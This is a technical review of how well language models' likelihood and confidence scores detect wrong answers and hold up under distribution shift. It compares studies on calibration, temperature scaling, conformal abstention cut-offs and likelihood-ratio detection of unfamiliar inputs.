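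Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared how well confidence separates right from wrong programs across problems and within a single problem. They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem, then asked them whether each program was correct. The confidence score was the probability of the token "Yes", not the likelihood of the program. For Qwen3-Coder, on problems in Python, C++ and Java, this score had an AUROC of 0.755 over all programs but only 0.629 among programs for the same problem. Four other methods, which used the models' internal states, had the same weakness. When trained on one language and tested on another, they had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.64 within a problem.

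The average AUROC of the "Yes" probability fell by only 0.003 or 0.004 under this change of language, but that isn't evidence that confidence stays reliable under shift. The score needs no training, so it has no training language, and the familiar and shifted averages cover the same three languages. Comparing benchmarks is more informative. Qwen3-Coder solved 55% of its attempts at competition-style problems (LiveCodeBench), where the score's AUROC was 0.815, and 40% of its attempts at practical tasks involving software libraries (BigCodeBench), where the AUROC was 0.650.

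### The tie to accuracy

Zenn and Geiping similarly found that likelihood was more strongly associated with correctness when accuracy was higher, across their benchmarks, models and decoding methods. The correlation between accuracy and the strength of this association was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. This suggests that likelihood is least useful where models do badly, which is also where people most need to catch errors.

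It is only suggestive, though, because the points in this analysis cluster by benchmark, so the correlations rest on little more than six datasets. These differ in many ways besides difficulty, such as whether the task is mathematics or obeying format instructions. The experiment also didn't vary how familiar the questions were.

An earlier multiple-choice study, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), found the same relationship by comparing models instead of datasets. It tested 14 chat models on the same five sets of questions, using the maximum softmax probability, which here is the probability of the token for the letter the model chose. The table shows seven of the models.

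| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. The relationship is loose, since SOLAR and Mixtral were both more accurate than Llama 2 70B but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues concluded that error detection should improve as models become more capable. That is a reasonable extrapolation for a fixed set of questions, but people also give more capable models harder questions.

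Low accuracy doesn't automatically reduce AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers. One reason for the relationship could be lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random from K options. Suppose also that known answers always get higher scores than guesses, while lucky and unlucky guesses get similar scores. Then

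$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{K}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k}{a}\right)$$

where a is accuracy and k/a is the share of right answers that the model actually knew. With four options, a model that is 90% accurate has an AUROC of 0.98. At 40% accuracy, half of the right answers are lucky guesses, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. No score could do better in this example without some way to tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

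### Harder medical questions

Lucky guesses can't fully explain a more recent failure on medical questions. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on three sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. Their confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options at the first token of the answer. Like Plaut and colleagues' score, it is based on single options rather than whole answers.

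| Questions | Options | Accuracy | AUROC for error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 4 | 72.2% | 0.781 |
| Health and biology (MMLU-Pro) | 3–10 | 80.8% | 0.891 |
| Specialist medicine (MedXpertQA) | 10 | 14.8% | 0.506 |

On the specialist questions, confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. The lucky-guess formula predicts 0.68 for a model with 14.8% accuracy and ten options, but the measured value has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.58, based on about 74 right answers out of 500. The model must therefore have been as confident in many wrong answers as in the ones it knew.

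This fits She and colleagues' suggestion that, when given ten options, the model concentrated its probability on plausible wrong ones. The model's five resampled answers also tended to repeat the same mistake.

Their figures for the specialist questions vary somewhat. A second comparison gives 0.45 for the same score, and a test on 200 of the questions gives 0.391. Taken literally, both would mean that the model was more confident when it was wrong, though 0.391 could plausibly arise by chance, since only about 30 of the 200 answers were right if accuracy was similar. In practice, all three figures mean that the score was useless on these questions.

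The failure mattered because She and colleagues wanted to use the score to have the model look up medical documents only when it was unsure. Looking up documents for every specialist question raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, and no rule based on confidence did better. On the licensing questions, where confidence was informative, looking up documents raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

This is a shift in difficulty and in the number of options, not away from a known set of fine-tuning data, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. The experiment also provides little evidence about stronger models. She and colleagues tested five much larger ones, the best of which got 57.5% of a sample of the specialist questions right, but technical constraints kept them from using token probabilities, so they asked these models to rate their own confidence.

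### Names in financial text

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested likelihood under shift more directly, using whole outputs, in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on about 1,000 sentences from company filings. The model had to list the people, organisations and places in each sentence in JSON, a standard data format with fixed punctuation and field names. They tested it on new filings, on financial news as a near shift, and on tweets about general topics as a far shift.

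They used the length-normalised likelihood of the whole output to predict whether each extracted name was right. For comparison, they also scored only the name's tokens. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Test text | Extracted names that were right | AUROC, whole output | AUROC, name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 40.5% | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| Financial news | 30.7% | 0.661 | 0.690 |
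| Tweets | 30.8% | 0.626 | 0.721 |

The whole-output score fell mostly with the near shift, dropping 0.178 from filings to news and only another 0.035 from news to tweets. In Ren and colleagues' summarisation experiment, only the far shifts clearly changed likelihood. If the same contrast appears elsewhere, likelihood could lose much of its ability to rank answers before its level changes noticeably.

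The model also showed harmful confidence on the tweets. Fewer than a third of the names it extracted were right, but the average per-token likelihood stayed above 0.9 even for wrong extractions. Zheng and colleagues attribute the high average to the JSON format, because the model gives the brackets, quotation marks and field names probabilities close to 1 whatever the text is about.

The name-only score partly tests this explanation. If dilution were the whole problem, leaving out the format tokens should have restored the AUROC under both shifts. On tweets, it clearly raised the AUROC, from 0.626 to 0.721. On news, the gain of 0.029 was about the size of the variation between training runs. On filings, scoring the whole output worked better than scoring only the names, perhaps because some format tokens carry information. For example, the token after a name determines whether the list ends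 or another name follows.

The improvement on tweets may also have come from the number of names in each one. The tweets had about two names each, while the filings and news sentences had about one. Every name in a sentence gets the same whole-output score, so that score can't separate a right name from a wrong one in the same sentence. Scoring names individually would therefore help more on tweets even without any dilution.

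Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss of ranking ability either. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its F1, a combined score for finding names and getting them right, was 46.2 on filings, 52.1 on news and 47.7 on tweets. The model did no worse on the shifted text, yet the AUROC of its whole-output likelihood fell from 0.764 on filings to 0.637 on tweets. This is one training run of a small model, but it suggests that good accuracy doesn't guarantee that likelihood ranks answers well.

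Ranking answers is also useful only if enough of them are right. In the filings, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but the error rate dropped below 2% when Zheng and colleagues kept only the 40% of sentences with the highest name-only confidence. About 95% of the tweets contained an error, and the researchers could not pick out a usefully large set of reliable ones with any score they tried.

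The three kinds of text differ in topic, date and annotation as well as style, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the damage. Extracting names into a rigid format also differs greatly from answering questions in prose, where fewer tokens are that predictable.

### Open-ended answers and the choice of grader

Multiple-choice answers and lists of names are easy to mark. For open-ended answers, researchers need a grader, and their choice of grader can determine whether likelihood appears to separate right answers from wrong ones.

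The kind of answer matters too. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested whole-answer likelihood on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On three datasets with short answers, it had average PRRs of 0.57 and 0.64. On three with longer outputs, the averages were −0.01 and −0.10, no better than chance. An automatic measure of factual consistency did the grading in both cases. (The study's shifts affect probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Likelihood needs no training, so its results are the same under every shift.)

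Ren and colleagues also used two of the three datasets with longer outputs, the BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles, though with a different model. Likelihood may therefore already be poor at ranking summaries of familiar articles, which would leave little ranking ability to lose under a shift. Length can't be the only problem, because Zenn and Geiping's clearest positive results came from worked solutions to maths problems. Unlike summaries, which vary in quality by degrees, these solutions end in an answer that is either right or wrong.

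The clearest example of the grader's influence comes from questions about things that don't exist. In *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on three datasets. CoQA contains questions about a passage. bAbI contains very short stories about people moving between rooms, and the model has to answer where someone is. ALCUNA contains questions about invented entities that its creators made from the attributes of real ones. A typical question asks for the latitude of an imaginary organism's habitat.

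The table shows the PRR of whole-answer likelihood under five ways of grading the same kind of output.

| Grader | CoQA | bAbI | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.398 | 0.074 | 0.607 |
| Text similarity (BERTScore) | 0.409 | 0.884 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 7B, a language model | 0.280 | 0.418 | −0.368 |
| Vicuna 7B, a language model | −0.089 | 0.065 | 0.113 |
| People | 0.155 | 0.575 | 0.512 |

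When Gemma grades the answers, likelihood separates right from wrong reasonably well on the two familiar datasets but is misleading on invented entities. When people grade them, likelihood works better on invented entities than on CoQA.

Wang, Moktar and colleagues relied mainly on Gemma to grade answers because its marks were close to those of the students who graded a sample from each dataset. They concluded that scores based on token probabilities suit familiar questions, while an answer's distance from the training data and the model's own assessment of its answer suit unfamiliar ones. But on the human grades for invented entities, the scores based on token probabilities did better. Perplexity had a PRR of 0.658 and whole-answer likelihood 0.512, compared with 0.334 and 0.395 for the two distance-based scores and 0.334 for self-assessment.

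Random marking errors can't explain a change of sign. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the average effect of such errors on AUROC when half of the answers are right. If a fraction p of the marks are wrong at random, the AUROC moves towards 0.5 by about

$$p\,\lvert 2A - 1 \rvert$$

where A is its true value. With 10% of the marks wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Random errors weaken a score's apparent performance but don't reverse it unless more than half of the marks are wrong, and the same holds for PRR. Gemma and the students must have disagreed systematically, in a way that was related to likelihood.

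A likely cause is how Wang, Moktar and colleagues treated refusals. For the invented entities, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and counted this as the best possible reply. But they asked the language-model graders only how well an answer matched the reference answer. Gemma may have given refusals no credit and wrong answers some credit for being the right kind of thing, such as a latitude. If so, and if the refusals also had high likelihoods, dropping the least likely answers would leave mostly refusals, and the PRR would be negative. Wang, Moktar and colleagues don't explain how they combined their rule for refusals with the graders' marks, so this is a guess.

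The rule also affects how to interpret the human result. Rewarding "I don't know" is sensible when nobody could know the answer. But most other replies to these questions were presumably wrong, so a score can get a high PRR just by ranking refusals above made-up answers. A default reply like "I don't know" can easily have a high likelihood. The 0.512 is therefore weak evidence that likelihood can separate true from false claims about unfamiliar things. It may show only that this model's refusals had higher likelihood than its made-up answers, and a model that never refused could give a very different result.

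The familiar datasets, CoQA and bAbI, supply a text that contains the answer, while the questions about invented entities come without one. Even with perfect grading, a difference in PRR could come from this change of task rather than from unfamiliarity. Wang, Moktar and colleagues used only one unfamiliar dataset and one model, released in 2023, so the comparison can't be checked against a second case.

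The choice of grader also makes a large difference on ordinary question sets. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* compared 14 uncertainty scores using the average verdict of several language-model judges. The likelihood of the greedy answer was among the top three scores in 37.5% of cases. When the researchers picked the grader that gave each score its best result, this rose to 68.8%, and the figure for perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. They recommend averaging results over several judges, and found that using four roughly halved the random variation in a score's measured performance. Averaging wouldn't correct a bias that the judges share, such as marking "I don't know" as a failure, and would make the misleading result look more precise.

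## Whether a confidence threshold set on familiar questions still holds

Operators usually choose a cut-off by having the model answer familiar questions with known answers and finding the lowest likelihood above which enough of its answers are right. The system then shows new answers that score above the cut-off and abstains on the rest. Good ranking is not enough for the cut-off to work on new questions, because a score can rank right answers above wrong ones in every set of questions while the accuracy at a given likelihood differs from one set to the next.

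### A failure that the abstention rate doesn't show

Suppose an operator sets a cut-off that the answers to 700 of 1,000 familiar questions pass, and 630 of those 700 answers are right. The table compares this case with two hypothetical shifts.

| Questions | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of shown answers | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 700 | 630 | 70 | 90% | 30% |
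| Near shift | 700 | 490 | 210 | 70% | 30% |
| Far shift | 250 | 125 | 125 | 50% | 75% |

Under the near shift, the likelihoods are the same as before, but accuracy at every likelihood level is 20 percentage points lower. The system shows three times as many wrong answers, and the operator can't see any change without grading them. Under the far shift, the answers that pass the threshold are even less accurate, but the operator can easily see the jump in abstentions. The system also shows fewer wrong answers in total, because it shows so few answers.

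Raising the cut-off can't bring accuracy back to 90% in the near-shift example. Even at a likelihood level where every familiar answer was correct, the shifted answers would be at most 80% accurate. Grading a small sample would reveal the problem. If the operator checks 50 shown answers and investigates when ten or more are wrong, the chance of a false alarm at 90% accuracy is about 2%, and the chance of detecting a drop to 70% is about 96%.

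In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed confidence cut-off from one set of questions to another. They asked Qwen3-14B trivia questions and then asked it whether each of its answers was true. Their score was the probability of "True" relative to "False", not the likelihood of the whole answer. They used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert this score into an estimated probability of being right, and showed answers with an estimate above 0.65. They then used the same conversion and cut-off on NQ-Open, which is based on Natural Questions.

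On TriviaQA, the system answered 40.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, it answered 21.2%, and 63.2% of those were wrong. If the confidence estimates had been accurate, at most 35% of the answers shown would have been wrong. Confidence fell on NQ-Open, but not nearly enough. An operator who saw the share of questions answered fall by about half might have concluded that the system was suitably cautious.

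Both error rates are probably too high, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer. When they reviewed 62 answers marked wrong, 40 turned out to be right. The sample wasn't representative, so it can't be used to correct either rate.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive constant τ before the conversion:

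$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of option i. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a τ below 1 makes them more extreme. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. To choose τ, one records the model's logits on n labelled questions and finds the value that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct options $y_i$:

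$$\min_{\tau > 0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p^{(\tau)}_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The same τ then applies to every later question.

Suppose a model chooses between two options and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, but is right only 75% of the time. The gap between the two logits is ln 9, or 2.20. Setting the temperature τ to 2 halves the gap and lowers the probability to 0.75, which matches the model's accuracy. On a shifted set of questions, the model again gives its choices 0.9 but is right 55% of the time. The scaled probability is still 0.75, which is now 20 points too high, and correcting it would take a τ of about 11. If the model is right 90% of the time on a third set, the original probabilities need no correction. The correct temperature differs across the three sets even though the logits are the same, so no single value works for all of them.

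In this two-option case, temperature scaling also doesn't improve the cut-off. It preserves the order of the answers, so the same answers pass a cut-off of 0.9 before scaling and 0.75 afterwards.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of fitting data matters. They tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from medicine, science and other subjects. They fitted the temperature either on questions of the same kind or on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The score was the probability of an answer letter, not the likelihood of a free-form answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

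| Model | No scaling | Temperature fitted on Alpaca | Temperature fitted on matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

With matched data, temperature scaling worked well for all four models. With Alpaca, it helped two models and made the other two worse than they were without scaling. This is a demanding test because Alpaca differs from the exam questions in both format and subject. A temperature might transfer better between two multiple-choice exams.

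Image classifiers showed this problem before today's language models existed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues distorted images in 16 ways at five levels of intensity and tracked the classifiers' class probabilities. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on mildly distorted images, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained classifiers stayed better calibrated.

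In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that temperature scaling can still be worth doing when it transfers imperfectly. They studied "decision models", language models that choose from a numbered list, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. They measured confidence as the probability of the option's number rather than the likelihood of a whole answer. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on four tasks and fitted a temperature on held-out examples of the same tasks. They then tested the models under domain shift on banking requests with 77 possible intents, financial news with 20 topics, and MMLU.

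| Model | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Domain shifts, before | Domain shifts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.178 | 0.018 | 0.346–0.582 | 0.095–0.114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.260–0.400 | 0.077–0.167 |

Fine-tuning and scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on both familiar and shifted tasks. Under shift, the ECE fell a great deal but stayed at least twice as high as on the familiar tasks, and more than five times as high for the smaller model. Someone who checked calibration only on familiar tasks would therefore have been much too optimistic.

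### Learning the calibration from one task

A correction more flexible than temperature, which is a single number, might transfer better. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested two such corrections on nine open reasoning models. They started from the length-normalised likelihood of the whole response, including the written-out reasoning, so their results are the most direct evidence here about the kind of likelihood this report examines.

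The researchers' two corrections can be fitted without knowing the correct answers. For each calibration question, the model writes two responses, and the researchers record whether the final answers agree. The simpler correction fits a curve that converts likelihood into the chance of agreement and never falls as likelihood rises. The other trains a small predictor of agreement on the model's internal state, then calibrates the predictor's output in the same way. Once fitted, both need only one response per question.

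The table compares calibration on questions from the same dataset with calibration on questions from a different dataset. The change of dataset was between GSM8K and a multilingual set for maths, and among science, trivia and web-search questions for question answering.

| Score | Maths, same dataset | Maths, different dataset | Questions, same dataset | Questions, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
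| Raw likelihood | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Likelihood, recalibrated | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned predictor, calibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

Raw likelihood was not fitted to any of these datasets, so its expected calibration error (ECE) barely changes. Recalibrating it more than halved the error on matched maths problems, but using a curve fitted to the other maths dataset made the error higher than with no correction. Recalibration and the learned predictor both helped under the question-answering shift and when calibrated on some languages and tested on others. In the language test, the ECE was 0.135 for raw likelihood, 0.081 for recalibrated likelihood and 0.076 for the learned predictor.

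Training a model to state its confidence, rather than using its sequence likelihood, has similar limits. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train two models to state their chance of being right, once before reasoning and once after answering. They rewarded the second estimate for being close to 1 when the answer was right and close to 0 when it was wrong. They then tested the models on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and both models got nearly all of them wrong.

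| Test | ECE, 7B model | Accuracy, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | Accuracy, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.028 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 81.7% |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 38.2% | 0.025 | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 63.0% | 0.111 | 57.0% |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 5.0% | 0.399 | 4.9% |

The larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as in maths, although its accuracy was much lower, so calibration can survive a large change of subject. But the model was poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where its confidence and accuracy differed by about 40 points. The maths figures may be slightly too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test to choose which version of each model to keep.

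They also trained models with rewards for correct answers only. For the 30B model, this raised the ECE of stated confidence from 0.137 to 0.162 on maths and from 0.248 to 0.400 on GPQA, so testing only on maths would have greatly understated the loss of calibration on GPQA.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

Pretraining encourages calibrated token probabilities because its loss is lowest when they match how often each token actually follows. Rewarding correct answers creates a different incentive. Suppose a model has evidence that answer A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If it writes A with probability q and earns one point for a right answer, its expected reward is

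$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest when q is 1, so the ideal strategy is to write A every time. That gives A a likelihood of 1 although it is right only 60% of the time. In practice, developers often limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, which weakens this effect.

Post-training can make calibration much worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, using a confidence score computed over the answer's token sequence. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral Nemo 12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. Before post-training, the models rarely made high-confidence errors (between 38 and 104 each) and gave low probabilities to answers about obscure subjects. After post-training, they gave made-up answers probabilities of 0.95 or more.

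*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also found that training models to follow instructions made them more overconfident in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites reports of the same effect from 2022 and 2023. One possible cause it describes is that some of the reward models developers use to grade responses during training score confident ones higher whether or not they are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for benchmark scores reward guesses.

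If a model is consistently overconfident, the operator can still get the accuracy they want by using labelled questions to set a higher cut-off. The greater danger is that post-training removes the link between likelihood and familiarity. If made-up answers about obscure subjects score above 0.95, a cut-off that worked on well-known subjects will let many of them through. The operator also has to set the cut-off again whenever the developer retrains the model.

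This evidence comes mostly from open models with up to 12 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. Without published calibration figures for the strongest current models, it isn't clear how far these numbers apply to them.

### What a conformal guarantee assumes

Conformal methods replace a judgement that a cut-off seems safe with a statistical guarantee. In the version used for abstention, the operator chooses a maximum error rate α for shown answers and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails. For each candidate cut-off, the method counts the errors among the calibration answers that pass. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate and accepts the cut-off only if the bound is no higher than α. If R is the true error rate among shown answers, the guarantee is

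$$P(R \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

In the example at the start of this section, 70 of the 700 familiar answers above the cut-off were wrong. With δ at 5%, the operator could certify an error rate of at most about 12%, provided they chose the cut-off before looking at these answers. To certify a limit of 10%, the operator would need at least 29 graded answers, even if the model made no errors.

The guarantee holds for any score, because a poor score leads to more abstentions. But it assumes that the calibration questions and the new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them all together from one pool. Otherwise, errors on the calibration questions are not a reliable guide to errors on the new ones. Under the near shift in the example, the true error rate is 30%, but the calculation would still certify 12% because it uses only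 familiar answers.

Even a change in the mix of easy and hard questions can break the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated a cut-off for Qwen3-4B on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions. They used the probability of the chosen option as the score and set the error limit at 10%. When half of the test questions were hard, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix didn't change. The average error rate was 9.9%, so many of these violations were probably small. The researchers had used the model's own confidence to define difficulty, which exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

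Changing the prompt did more harm for one model. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old cut-off, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. The same change reduced the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B to below 5%, so it is hard to predict whether errors will rise or fall.

A transferred cut-off can also be too strict. Salem and colleagues carried cut-offs from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and the system then answered no questions. They call the score a negative log-likelihood, which suggests it covers the whole answer, but they define it exactly only for multiple choice. They attribute the failure to differences between the datasets, such as the style of the answers. However, the system also answered nothing when they calibrated only on TriviaQA, using up to 500 questions, so transfer can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps no cut-off on this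 score could meet the 10% limit on TriviaQA.

Saeed and colleagues found with their decision models that two scores can rank answers almost equally well and still differ in how safely their cut-offs transfer. They certified cut-offs for a 10% error limit using familiar tasks and two kinds of shifted questions, then tested them on nine other shifts with three training runs each. Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limit in 15 of the 27 tests when the score was the top option's probability, and in five when it was a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two. The learned score led to somewhat more abstentions, but Saeed and colleagues suggest that the main problem is that a probability such as 0.6 means something different with four options than with 77. On the banking and financial questions, no cut-off could have helped much, because 30–60% of the model's choices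 were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in.

A threshold can still hold on a new dataset after its guarantee is lost. *CARE* (2026) took thresholds set on one dataset to limit omissions from medical summaries and applied them to another. The measured violation stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept violations well below the limit on their original datasets, which left room for some deterioration. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and found that error rates on another stayed broadly in line with their targets. Both checks required labelled data from the new dataset.

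Labelled examples of the new kind of question can restore the guarantee, but the operator must first notice that the questions have changed. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama on the science questions, 25 labelled examples were too few to certify any answers. The system could answer 28% of questions with 50 examples, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

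## Comparing likelihood with a reference model or with distance from the training data

The likelihood of an answer doesn't measure how rare the question is, so one remedy is to measure rarity separately. The likelihood of the question isn't enough, because a text can be improbable just because it is long or contains an uncommon name. The methods below try to correct for this by comparing each input with general text as well as with the fine-tuning data. Some use the likelihoods of two models, and others use distances between a model's internal representations.

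### Dividing by the base model's likelihood

A fine-tuned model starts out as a pretrained base model, and developers often still have both. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text x by

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less likely, which suggests that it is unlike the fine-tuning data.

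Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on contracts, and two texts both have a likelihood of 10⁻³⁰ under it. One is a contract clause full of rare legal terms, to which the base model gives 10⁻³⁶. The other is a sentence from a recipe in everyday words, to which the base model gives 10⁻²⁶. The raw likelihoods tie, but the ratio is 10⁻⁶ for the clause and 10⁴ for the recipe. Taking logarithms shows what cancels:

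$$\log S(x) = \sum_{t} \bigl[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr]$$

The end of a stock phrase has a high probability under both models, and a rare surname has a low probability under both, so neither contributes much to the score. Most of it comes from tokens whose probabilities changed during fine-tuning.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma also gives a theoretical argument for using a ratio. If we knew the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar text, the best detector would rank inputs by the ratio of their probabilities under the two. Nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar text, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in, assuming that unfamiliar inputs will still be ordinary human language. Using raw likelihood amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to be any string of characters, even though most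 strings are gibberish.

### Results under far and near shift

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned separately on each kind of familiar text. The likelihoods are of the input, not of an answer.

| Familiar text | Shifted text | Shift | AUROC, raw likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | far | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews (IMDB) | far | 0.755 | 1.000 |
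| Requests to an assistant (ROSTD) | Out-of-scope requests | near | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | near | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Requests of other kinds | near | 0.821 | 0.917 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that raw likelihood ranked almost every pair backwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to newsgroup posts being much longer than single sentences. But they compared the ratio with whole-text likelihood, not with perplexity, which adjusts for length and might have fixed much of the problem without a second model.

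The ratio can also work better on longer texts. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each token in a newsgroup post by 0.1 on average, the total increase is 5 for a 50-token post and 50 for a 500-token post. Long familiar texts are therefore easier to recognise, which may have contributed to the perfect scores. The near-shift results are more convincing because familiar and unfamiliar requests to an assistant are both usually short.

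CLINC150 was the hardest case. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests would also have flagged 38% of the familiar ones, compared with 54% for raw likelihood. An earlier method that uses the labels of the 150 kinds of request did much better, with an AUROC of 0.982.

### Scoring the question, the answer or both

A short question contains little text from which to compute a ratio, so Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write an answer and tried four ratios: for the question, the answer without the question, the two together, and the answer given the question. The last is the closest to answer likelihood. They used versions of Llama 2 specialised in maths, law and medicine, and treated questions from outside each model's specialty as shifted. The table shows how well each ratio detected the general yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

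| Specialist model | Familiar questions | Question | Answer alone | Question and answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K | 0.054 | 0.505 | 0.480 | 0.716 |
| Maths | MATH | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.636 | 0.751 |
| Law | CaseHOLD | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.269 | 0.131 |
| Medicine | PubMedQA | 0.927 | 0.801 | 0.907 | 0.352 |

Zhang and colleagues favour scoring the answer alone. This was the most consistent method and almost always did better than chance, but it was the best only for the law model. The best ratio for maths was the worst for law and medicine. Someone choosing a ratio for a new model would need examples of both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the ratio might still not suit other unfamiliar questions.

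A short calculation shows how the answer-given-question ratio can rank questions backwards. Because the fine-tuned model samples the answer a to question q,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log S(a \mid q)\bigr] = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\cdot \mid q) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's answers to this question, and it can't be negative. The ratio therefore flags the questions on which fine-tuning changed the answers least. This works if training on maths mainly changes answers to maths questions. But a specialist model can also apply its training to questions outside its specialty. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, the maths model calculated 60% of 50 states and answered 30. If fine-tuning changes answers to general questions more than to specialist ones, the ranking reverses, as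 it did for the law model.

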